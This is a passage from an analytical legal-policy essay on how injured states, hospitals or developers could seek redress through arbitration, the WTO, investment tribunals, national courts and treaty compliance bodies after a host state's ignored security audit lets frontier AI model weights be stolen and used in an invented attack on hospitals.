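The provision on secret evidence would need the most care. Both states could choose three engineers from a list agreed when the treaty was made. In the invented case, the engineers would read the audit report, the developer's repair records and the logs of who had opened the weight files, then answer written questions from the arbitrators, such as whether the thief had used the reported flaw. The injured state would see the answers but not the layout of the data centre, so it would have to accept some findings it could not check. This is a disadvantage, though perhaps a smaller one than having no access to the evidence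 at all.

The clause should also bar states from deciding for themselves whether national security excludes a case. Frontier models have military uses, so a host state could otherwise apply that exception to almost any leak. A narrower exception for models built solely for the armed forces would be easier to defend, but a government could then move its most dangerous model into a military programme to avoid the duty.

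### Would a major power accept it?

A major power such as the United States or China has some reasons to agree to arbitration. It may be the next victim, if criminals steal a model from a rival's less careful developer and use it against its hospitals. With a cap on compensation, it would know the most it could owe. Submitting a dispute to arbitrators would also halt most countermeasures once the breach had ended. And a government that wants others to accept intrusive audits will be more persuasive if it accepts some outside judgment of its own conduct.

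The objections are stronger for the states that matter most, those with many frontier developers. Such a state has more weights to lose, so it would expect to defend more claims than it brought. Its security agencies would dislike foreign experts learning the weaknesses of its data centres, even under strict rules. Arbitrators would also have to decide what counted as reasonable security against the best attackers, and a government might reasonably doubt that three lawyers would decide this correctly. In 2005 the United States withdrew from a similar arrangement, the protocol that had allowed Germany, and later Mexico, to sue it over consular rights.

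Careful drafting could address much of the concern about secrecy, but it could not change which countries host the developers. A binding clause with large damages therefore seems unlikely to attract the United States or China soon. Both countries, along with Russia, have accepted a weaker model in the Space Liability Convention. If negotiations over damage from a space object have not settled the claim within a year, either side can demand a claims commission, and the other cannot stop it by refusing to appoint a member. The commission should decide within a year, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

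No state appears to have used that procedure, so its practical value is uncertain. In a dispute over model weights, it could give the injured state an independent finding on the ignored audit in under three years. The injured state could use that finding in negotiations, but the procedure would not compel the host state to pay the $180 million.

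## Trade, investment and national courts

The United States and China reject the ICJ's general jurisdiction, but both accepted the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures when they joined. Many states also allow foreign investors to take them to arbitration, and national courts hear some claims against foreign governments. Governments designed these procedures for disputes over things like tariffs, patents and seized factories. In the invented case, the hospitals have little chance of using any of them to recover their $400 million from the host state.

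| Forum | Who could claim | What it could award | What the hospitals could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | The government of a foreign developer whose secrets the host state's law fails to protect | A recommendation to change the law, then permission to suspend trade benefits | Nothing |
| Investment tribunal | A foreign developer with an investment in the host state | Compensation for the developer's own loss | Nothing |
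| Courts of the injured state | The hospitals or their government | Damages, if no immunity applies | Probably nothing from the host state, possibly damages from the developer |
| Courts of the host state | The hospitals | Whatever domestic law allows | Nothing from the government if the host is the United States, possibly damages from the developer |

### What trade law requires for secrets

WTO members must follow the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS). Article 39 protects "undisclosed information", which includes trade secrets. To be protected, the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such material. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

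The weights of a closed frontier model should easily meet the secrecy and value conditions for trade secret protection. A developer that ignored an auditor's warning might fail the condition on reasonable steps, so the carelessness that helps prove the host state's breach could also weaken the developer's own rights. If someone posts the weights online, they may stop being secret. Copyright is an uncertain substitute, because TRIPS protects computer programs but not mathematical concepts as such, and it is unsettled whether numbers produced by training count as anyone's expression.

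A bigger problem for the injured state is that Article 39 only requires governments to give people and companies "the possibility of preventing" others from dishonestly disclosing, acquiring or using their secrets. A host state with a good trade secrets law and working courts could ignore the auditor, fail to prevent the theft and still meet that duty. TRIPS also obliges each member to protect the nationals of other members, but the developer in the invented case is a national of the host state, and the hospitals are not complaining about a lost trade secret.

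A claim would be more plausible if the developer were foreign and the host state failed to help it after the theft. Suppose a Canadian developer keeps its weights in the host state, a thief sells a copy to a local company, and the local courts refuse to intervene. A footnote to Article 39 extends protection against buyers who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that the seller had obtained the secret dishonestly. Canada could argue that the host state had denied the developer any means of stopping the buyer.

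### How a WTO case would proceed

Canada would first request consultations. If these failed to settle the dispute within 60 days, it could ask for a panel, usually of three people. The host state could block Canada's first request for a panel but not its second. WTO members adopt a panel's report unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it.

If Canada won, the host state would have a reasonable period to change its law or practice. If it did not comply, Canada could seek permission to suspend trade concessions equivalent to the continuing harm. The WTO does not normally award compensation for past losses, so the developer would not be paid for the theft even if Canada won on every claim.

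The WTO's dispute system is weak at the appeal stage. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, arguing that the body exceeded its powers, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to take new cases. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which stops the other members from adopting the panel's report. The United States did this after panels ruled in December 2022 against its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rules for Hong Kong goods.

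China, the EU and some other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The United States has not joined. A complaint against China by another participant could therefore end in a binding award, but the United States could leave a complaint against itself unresolved indefinitely.

### The EU's case against Chinese court orders

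The EU has tested China's willingness to answer an intellectual property claim, in a dispute over patents that companies must use to meet technical standards, such as those for mobile phones. China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025) reports that in August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court held that Chinese courts could issue anti-suit injunctions, which forbid a patent owner from enforcing its patents in foreign courts, and could fine an owner 1 million yuan a day for disobeying.

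The EU began proceedings in February 2022, and the WTO established a panel in January 2023, according to JD Supra's *EU v China*. After about two years, the panel agreed that China had a policy of restricting patent owners in this way and had not been open enough about its court rulings, but rejected the EU's main claims. The EU appealed in April 2025, and on 21 July the arbitrators ruled that the policy violated TRIPS. They recommended that China bring its measures into line with the agreement, according to Third World Network.

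China took part throughout, unlike in the South China Sea arbitration. It had agreed on appeal procedures with the EU in July 2023, before either side knew how the panel would rule (dates from ABS News Service, 2025). This is fairly good evidence that China will answer a commercial complaint at the WTO, where it brings cases of its own. But the EU was asking China to change a policy on patent lawsuits, and a complaint that Chinese intelligence officers had stolen an American model would be a much harder test.

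The award might help with such a complaint. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* explains that the arbitrators held that members must carry out TRIPS "without frustrating" other members' systems for protecting intellectual property. A government that steals trade secrets abroad arguably frustrates those systems. But this would extend the ruling well beyond its facts, because the Chinese orders stopped companies from using foreign courts, whereas a theft leaves the developer free to sue. The award is also controversial. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises it for departing from established readings of the agreement and reducing members' freedom to set their own policies.

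### The security exception

A government could also defend itself on national security grounds. TRIPS and the WTO's agreement on trade in goods both allow a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States says each government alone decides when this exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed.

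The leading case, Russia – Traffic in Transit, concerned limits Russia placed on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In 2019 the panel held that the panel, not Russia, could decide whether an emergency existed. Russia also had to identify its essential security interests in good faith, and its measures had to be at least plausibly connected with protecting them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had become an obvious emergency by 2014.

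A panel applied the same test to TRIPS in 2020, in a case closer to stolen weights. Qatar complained that a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was showing a Qatari company's sports channels and that Saudi Arabia had not prosecuted it. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar justified measures that kept the company from hiring Saudi lawyers, but saw no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute pirates. A host state that let local companies use a stolen model might have similar trouble explaining how this protected its security. But the duty to prosecute in TRIPS covers commercial copyright piracy and trademark counterfeiting, not the theft of secrets. Saudi Arabia appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, and the two countries later settled.

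In the Hong Kong labelling case, the WTO panel described an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. An injured state that banned chip exports to the host state after a leak might need to rely on the security exception for such emergencies. One careless leak would probably not amount to an emergency, though a breakdown in relations afterwards might. In December 2022, China complained to the WTO about American chip export controls. Given that complaint, a future WTO complaint seems more likely to concern a state's response to a leak than the leak itself.

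### Claims by a foreign developer

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring its own claim against a government, without persuading its home state to act. In many of these treaties, states promise investors "full protection and security", which tribunals usually treat as a duty of reasonable care. In 1990 arbitrators considered a claim by a Hong Kong company that had lost its shrimp farm during a Sri Lankan military operation against Tamil rebels. They could not establish who had destroyed the farm, but they ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 because it had not taken reasonable precautions to prevent the destruction.

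A foreign developer could make a similar argument if the host state ignored a warning about the data centre that held the developer's weights. The developer would need an investment in that state. A company that had built a data centre there would qualify, but one that rented servers by the hour might not.

The developer would also have to show that "security" covers computer networks. The tribunal in Saluka v Czech Republic (2006) thought the promise of security mainly protected investments from physical force, while Azurix v Argentina (2006) read it more broadly. The 2012 American model treaty limits the promise to the police protection that customary law requires. All of these readings would cover the theft of a disk from the developer's premises, but the narrower ones would be a poor fit for hacking from another country.

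For many of the main AI powers, the necessary treaty does not exist:

| Home and host states | Position |
|---|---|
| United States and China | No treaty; negotiations began in 2008 but stalled |
| United States and Russia | Signed a treaty in 1992 that never entered into force |
| United States and the UK, Japan or India | No treaty that allows investors to bring such claims |
| United States and Canada | Their 2020 trade agreement does not allow investor claims over new investments |
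| United States and South Korea | Their trade agreement allows investor claims |
| China and Germany | A treaty allows investor claims |
| China and the UK | A 1986 treaty allows arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation |

A developer without treaty protection can sometimes gain it by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host state, but it has to do so early. In 2015 a tribunal rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Australia because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when the dispute was already foreseeable.

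Some older treaties offer another route. American friendship treaties with Germany and Japan from the 1950s entitle each side's companies to "the most constant protection and security" and let either government take a dispute to the ICJ. If someone stole a German developer's weights from an American data centre, Germany could therefore have a claim to bring before the Court without needing new consent from the United States. The claim would still have to overcome an exception for essential security interests. In a 1989 case about an American-owned factory in Sicily, judges of the Court said that a similar provision did not guarantee that property would never be disturbed.

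An investment tribunal could award the developer money, though it would also struggle to value the loss, because the developer still has the weights. It could not compensate the hospitals, which had no investment in the host state.

### Suing a foreign government at home

The hospitals might prefer to sue the host state in their own country's courts, but state immunity would probably stop them. Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* explains that in the United States and, under a recent law, in China, people can sue a foreign state over its non-governmental acts but not its governmental ones. Deciding how strictly to supervise an AI developer is almost certainly a governmental act, unlike, for example, buying office furniture.

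The American state of Missouri tested these limits in a case somewhat like a weight leak. In April 2020 it sued China and eight Chinese bodies over the Covid-19 pandemic. It alleged that negligence had let the virus escape from a laboratory in Wuhan, that officials had concealed the outbreak, and that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. The defendants did not appear, but American courts must consider a foreign state's immunity even in its absence. The trial court dismissed the whole case. An appeals court upheld most of that decision in 2024 but revived the hoarding claim.

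In *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China*, Stras (2024), writing for the majority, considered two exceptions to immunity. One covers injuries and property damage in the United States, unless they result from a government's policy choices. As far as the judges could tell from the complaint, Chinese law neither required nor prohibited any of the conduct Missouri described, so they treated that conduct as a policy choice. The hospitals would have a better argument if the host state's law had required officials to act on the audit.

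Even then, other American courts might reject their claim because the wrongful conduct took place abroad. In 2017 an appeals court in Washington held that Ethiopia was immune from a claim that it had used spyware to monitor a man in Maryland, because it had sent the spyware from outside the United States. On that reasoning, a foreign intelligence service that attacked American hospitals from abroad would also be immune. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 would have removed immunity for such attacks, but it did not become law.

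The other exception covers commercial activity that has a direct effect in the United States. The judges held that even if the laboratory's research was commercial, any harm from it was too indirect. Infected people had to travel, the virus had to reach Missouri, and governments had to issue stay-at-home orders before the economy suffered. A claim over weights would have the same problem, because someone had to steal the file and someone had to use it against the hospitals. Under the law of state responsibility, the gang's role would not necessarily excuse the host state, but here it could keep the case out of court.

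The hoarding claim survived because buying up masks and selling them is something a private trader might do, and the resulting shortage did not depend on anyone else's decisions. The judges disagreed about this, and Letters Blogatory's *The Chinese lawsuit against Missouri* also considers the ruling wrong.

### A $24 billion judgment and no money

In March 2025 the trial judge awarded Missouri $24.49 billion in a default judgment. By then the state had recast the hoarding claim as a breach of competition law, which allows triple damages. The judge accepted an estimate that Missouri would lose $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added about $123 million for overspending on protective equipment, and tripled the total.

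Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* calls the damages calculation "fanciful". It points out that the judge did not discuss causation and that US law may not allow triple damages against a foreign state itself. China could have raised both points but chose not to take part. The judgment is therefore a poor guide to what the hospitals could recover in a contested case.

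Collecting a judgment is harder still, because a state's property has broader immunity than the state itself. Missouri can seize the Chinese state's property only if China used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, which here means hoarding masks. It also can't take a company's assets merely because the owner is Chinese. In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. That month a court in Mississippi awarded that state more than $25 billion in a similar case. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) predicts that both states will fail to collect.

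Even so, on 31 August 2026 Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the American court to cancel the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026), from Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Missouri replied that the request came too late. Chinese bodies have also sued Missouri for defamation in Wuhan, where a court has accepted the case. They want an apology and reportedly about $53 billion, more than twice Missouri's award, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Experts quoted by the Salina Post (2025) warned that the dispute could expose American assets abroad to retaliation.

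A government whose hospitals were attacked could change its own immunity law to help them sue, but doing so might break international law. After Italian courts allowed claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes, the ICJ held in 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. The court made no exception for massacres and forced labour, so it is unlikely to make one for a state's failure to act on a security audit.

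### Other defendants, other courts

A state usually has no immunity in its own courts, but its domestic law may still protect it from claims. In the United States, the law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if the negligence took place in Washington. Foreign hospitals therefore could not use it to sue over an attack on their computers.

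The developer is a private company and has no state immunity, so the hospitals could sue it in the host state, or in their own state if it does enough business there. They would have to show that it owed a duty of care to people who had never been its customers, and that its negligence caused the loss despite the criminals' part in it. Courts may well refuse to extend liability that far. But of the claims the hospitals themselves could bring, this one is the most likely to produce money, because an AI company with customers abroad has assets that a court can seize. Whatever the developer paid would reduce the compensation that the injured state could claim from the host state for the same loss.

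## Treaty bodies that review compliance

A treaty can set up its own committee or council to check whether the parties are complying, and this body can act without a lawsuit. It could take up an ignored audit before a thief copied the weights, and a state whose hospitals weren't damaged could bring the complaint. But compliance bodies rarely award compensation, so one for AI would probably do more to protect future models than to recover the hospitals' $400 million.

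No compliance body covers model weights. The best evidence of how one might work comes from four existing systems with mixed records and from draft AI treaties that no state has adopted.

### Who starts a case and who decides it

States design these procedures mainly to help one another comply, but a case can end in harsher measures, such as suspending a party's rights. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* explains this for environmental treaties. Arms control bodies work similarly, but they have less help to offer and more reason to suspect cheating.

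| System | Who can start a case | Who decides | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Any party, the secretariat, or the state itself | All the parties, advised by a committee of ten | Suspension of treaty rights, including trading rights |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | Expert reviewers, any party, or the state itself | Ten individuals | A lower emissions limit next time and a ban on selling emission permits |
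| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | A council of 41 states or, for the heaviest measures, all the parties | Suspension of rights, recommended sanctions, referral to the UN |
| Nuclear safeguards | The agency's inspectors | A board of 35 states | Loss of nuclear assistance, referral to the UN Security Council |

No state has a veto in any of these four bodies, but the Security Council's five permanent members can still veto action on matters referred to the Council.

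### Ozone: help before penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) of the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, a government that doubts another's compliance writes to the secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the other government has three months to answer. The file must reach the committee that reviews compliance within six months.

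The committee consists of ten elected parties and normally meets twice a year. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A party involved in a case may not help write or adopt the committee's recommendations on it. The committee looks for an amicable solution, and the full meeting of the parties then decides what to do.

A government can also report its own noncompliance. Israel did so after it exceeded its 2024 limit for one group of chemicals, and told the committee it was working on a plan to return to compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the 1996 deadline. The parties supported international funding for Russia but restricted its exports of the chemicals, although Russia objected. Russia closed its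 CFC plants at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

The procedure works less well when a government doesn't answer. At the committee's 76th meeting, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat was still pursuing a party that had not confirmed in almost five years that it had a licensing system.

A body for model weights would need to move much faster, and it could hardly rely on an invitation from a state that had already ignored its own auditor. But Russia's case suggests that money and pressure can work together. A host state with a poorly protected data centre might accept foreign security engineers who came to help, even if it would refuse them as inspectors. The United States and China would probably refuse them in either role.

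### Kyoto: a fixed penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol limited industrial countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012. The ten members of its enforcement branch served as individuals, not as government delegates. Teams of experts reviewed each country's figures and could refer problems to the branch without any government having to accuse another.

The penalty was 1.3 times the excess, so a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would lose 130 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. It would also have to write a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime.

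The branch had some success with reporting failures. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because the country's system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system, and the branch lifted the suspension that November. Greece wanted its trading rights back and could repair the fault within months. A host state that needs foreign chips and has an unrepaired security flaw is in roughly the same position.

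Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would leave the protocol and said that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended, so the protocol's enforcement branch never ruled on whether Canada had met its limit.

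Canada might have escaped the penalty even if it had stayed in the protocol. The deduction applied to the next period, and a country could refuse a new limit for that period or negotiate a looser one. The parties also never adopted the amendment that the protocol required before penalties could be legally binding. States drafting a weight-security treaty could avoid some of these problems by letting the treaty's compliance body suspend a benefit that the host state already has, as the branch did with Greece.

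### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides stronger powers. Any member can request a challenge inspection, in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to any site in another member state. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a request in return.

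Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but chemical attacks continued. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry that had been identifying the attackers, so in June 2018 members of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, voted 82 to 24 to give that job to its own staff. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

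The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. The OPCW had never done this to a member before.

Syria lost its vote four years after the attacks, and the suspension doesn't seem to have changed the behaviour of Bashar al-Assad's government. Inspectors gained real cooperation only after that government fell in December 2024. A host state that lost its vote in an AI treaty would still have its developers and their weights. The 2018 vote is the more useful precedent, because a majority got around a Security Council veto by giving the treaty's own staff the power to investigate.

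### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under safeguards agreements with individual states. If its inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the board. The board can call on the state to correct the breach and can report the breach to the Security Council.

The board first found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. A 2015 deal lifted most of them in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left the deal in 2018. In 2019, the inspectors began asking Iran to explain uranium particles found at places it had never declared.

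The board passed five resolutions calling for cooperation before it again found Iran in non-compliance, on 12 June 2025. The text of that decision, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three undeclared sites and states that the agency could not tell whether the nuclear material from them had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

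The inspectors still had physical evidence, even though Iran had cleaned some of the sites. An agency investigating a weight leak would have much less, because copying a file leaves no particles and the developer usually controls the access logs. A treaty would therefore need to require developers to store those logs where they could not alter them.

#### How the sanctions came back

In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put off formally reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, but UN sanctions returned that September by another route. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, any state in the deal could complain of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain complained on 28 August, a resolution to keep the sanctions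 lifted failed on 19 September, and they returned at the end of the month. China and Russia denied that this was legally valid.

Under this arrangement, a permanent member cannot use its veto to stop the sanctions, as it usually could. An AI treaty could copy it. For example, a host state could lose its right to import AI chips if it did not fix a problem found in an audit within 90 days, unless the treaty's council voted to extend the deadline. The permanent members agreed to the arrangement for Iran, but they would be much slower to accept an automatic penalty that could apply to themselves.

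The board reported the 2025 breach to the Security Council more than a year after finding it. In June 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States introduced another resolution, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The resolution called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it. A later resolution to report Iran passed by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China again voted against it.

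#### Did the pressure work?

Iran became less cooperative after each of the two 2025 resolutions. It responded to the June finding by announcing a new enrichment site, according to the German broadcaster DW. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections after another critical resolution in November.

The board was not solely responsible for this. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June vote, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later, which gave Iran other reasons to keep inspectors away. Iran had also been withholding answers for years before the finding. Still, the record gives little reason to think that a formal finding alone will get inspectors into a closed facility.

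### Would a leak fall under the MIRI draft?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty with unusually detailed enforcement articles. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would monitor AI chips and training.

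None of the draft's 15 articles requires a state to keep model weights secure, though an appendix advises governments to protect AI projects from terrorists and rogue states. The articles limit chips, training runs and research. The technical body could ask for copies of models it was monitoring, and would itself have to "maintain robust security practices".

In the invented case, a complaint about the ignored audit would therefore probably fail. Article I forbids states to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and the injured state could argue that guarding a powerful model badly is one of them. This argument is weak, because the article is about developing AI, not guarding it, and because the draft accepts that people will go on using models whose weights are already public.

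The gang that attacked the hospitals might not cause a violation either. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of calculations it takes. It bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP and requires no report of training below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower figure. Removing a model's safeguards would normally take far less computation than that.

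By the draft's figures, a foreign government that stole the weights could cross the upper limit in under three hours with 10,000 H100 chips. The violation would then be that government's unauthorised training, and the complaint would be against it. The host state would still have broken no rule in the draft by failing to prevent the theft.

Adding the missing duty to secure weights would be formally easy. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could add it without a vote by the other parties.

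### Inspections that need two signatures

Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host state must give access within 24 hours of the Council calling for the inspection. The host and requesting states must both approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

All of this requires a consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block any inspection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object, whereas under the draft a single objection can stop it.

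MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead lets a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. This version would be fairer to a small injured state, but the United States and China, whose participation any such treaty needs, would be more likely to accept the two-member version. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting both governments run their own verification and see everything the technical body learns. These rights help China check on the United States, but the state with the damaged hospitals does not have them.

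### What the draft lets states do by force

Under Article XII, a party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The party decides for itself and doesn't need the Council's approval first.

The article does set limits:

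- The action must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping superintelligence.
- Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
- It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.
- It must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

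One objection is that the draft treaty would permit force that the UN Charter forbids, and no treaty can override the Charter. The draft relies on self-defence, but it would allow force before any attack and against states that had never joined. The Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards and by consensus, so the United States could block a finding that its air strike was disproportionate. Other parties would have promised not to answer a "measured" strike with sanctions or reprisals.

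Scher and colleagues reply that governments will take such action anyway if they are frightened enough, and that written limits make abuse less likely. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes. This argument has some merit, because a duty to publish the purpose and end point of an attack would be an improvement on Stuxnet. But the examples show only that states use force, not that they are permitted to, and limits that the attacker interprets are rather weak.

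A leak alone would not justify Protective Actions against the host state. But the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so if a government that stole the model trained it past 10²³ FLOP, every other party would have an argument for attacking its data centre.

### The hospital complaint, day by day

If the parties had amended the draft to require states to act on security audits, and had extended inspections to cover that duty, Article XI would govern the complaint. It gives the host state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to provide clarification, but sets no deadline for the Executive Council. The dates after day 6 in the table are therefore assumed, and are fairly optimistic.

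| Time | An ordinary party is the host state | The United States is the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The injured state notifies the host state, the technical body's director and the Council | The same |
| 36 hours | The host state must acknowledge the notice | The same |
| Day 5 | The host state says it has fixed the flaw but offers no proof | The same |
| Day 6 | The injured state asks the Council for an inspection | The same |
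| Day 8 | The United States and China agree to it | The United States refuses |
| Day 9 | Inspectors enter the data centre | The injured state asks the Council to have the technical body collect documents, and the United States refuses again |
| Day 14 | The inspectors report that the flaw is still open | There is no report |
| Day 16 | The Council finds a violation and orders extra monitoring | The complaint stays open indefinitely |

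The timetable in the left-hand column is very fast. Under the ozone procedure, the same complaint might not reach the committee for six months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the first reply alone.

Even so, the hospitals would receive nothing from this procedure, because compensation is not among the remedies listed for the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The injured state could use the inspectors' report to prove the breach in another forum, but it would still have to prove causation.

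If China were the host state, the right-hand column would be the same, so the procedure would be weakest against the two countries that host most of the leading developers. If Chinese intelligence had stolen an American model, both countries, as members of the Council, might prefer to avoid an inspection, since the inspectors could embarrass the United States over its security and China over the theft.

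The ozone committee's rule that a party may not help decide its own case would not solve this problem, because the Council has only two members and China would be left as the sole judge of the United States. The rule needs a larger council, such as the 15-member one in MIRI's other draft, where an American objection would be one vote among many.

The other member would still have some leverage under the two-member version. Exports of chip-making equipment between parties also need the Council's consensus, so China could hold up an American sale until the United States let inspectors in. But China would do this for its own reasons, so the injured state would have to persuade it to use that leverage in response to harm to another country's hospitals.

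### Treaties that would audit security

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes much closer to a duty to secure weights. It would require audits of developers' security and risk management, which accredited private firms could carry out. Government AI safety institutes would test the models, and if an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

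The proposal gives less detail on what happens when a state fails to act. It makes the power to pause depend on tests of the model, not on the security audit, although an institute might reasonably decide that a badly guarded model poses an unacceptable risk of misuse. International inspectors might visit, but each state would be responsible for enforcement on its own territory. In the invented case, the auditor did the job properly and the host government ignored the result. The treaty would make that inaction a clearer breach but would not give anyone else the power to correct it.

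A small but useful change would be to require auditors to notify the treaty's secretariat, as well as the host government, of serious findings. Other parties could then learn that a flaw had not been fixed without learning how to exploit it. The host state would reasonably worry about leaks from the secretariat, so the secretariat's notice should give only the severity of the flaw and the deadline for repair.

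Scholefield and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others to enforce AI standards through trade. An international organisation would certify countries that enforce agreed standards, including security requirements, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A host state that ignored its auditors could lose its certificate. That penalty resembles Greece's suspension from emissions trading more than Syria's loss of its vote. It would probably work best against countries that sell or buy a lot of AI, although a boycott of American models would also hurt the countries imposing it.

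A more recent proposal, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), doesn't fill the gap. It recommends binding rules only for loss of control over AI and for its misuse to cause biological, cyber or military harm. An attack on hospitals with a stolen model could well count as cyber misuse, but the paper sets out no duty to guard weights and would leave incident reporting voluntary. It also recommends that development banks fund open models that any country can use. A treaty that combined such funding with weight security would have to specify which models developers may publish and which they must protect.

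### Would penalties keep leaks secret?

If a government reports that model weights have been stolen, other countries can warn their hospitals and look for the copies, but they also gain evidence for a claim against it. Heavy penalties may therefore discourage states from reporting leaks, though they may also make states take more care to prevent them.

Suppose a host state expects to pay $180 million if it reports the theft, and thinks there is a 25% chance that others will discover the theft if it stays silent. If it would also pay $180 million after discovery, hiding the theft has an expected cost of only $45 million, so a government that cared only about money would hide it. To deter concealment through penalties alone, the treaty would have to make the state pay more than $720 million when a concealed theft is discovered.

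The calculation suggests that the gap between the two bills matters more than the size of either, though the 25% is a guess and governments also care about other things, including their reputation and the chance that their own hospitals will be next. If the treaty capped liability for a promptly reported leak at $40 million, reporting the leak would be cheaper than hiding it, even without an extra penalty for concealment. A fund paid for by frontier developers could cover the hospitals' other $140 million.

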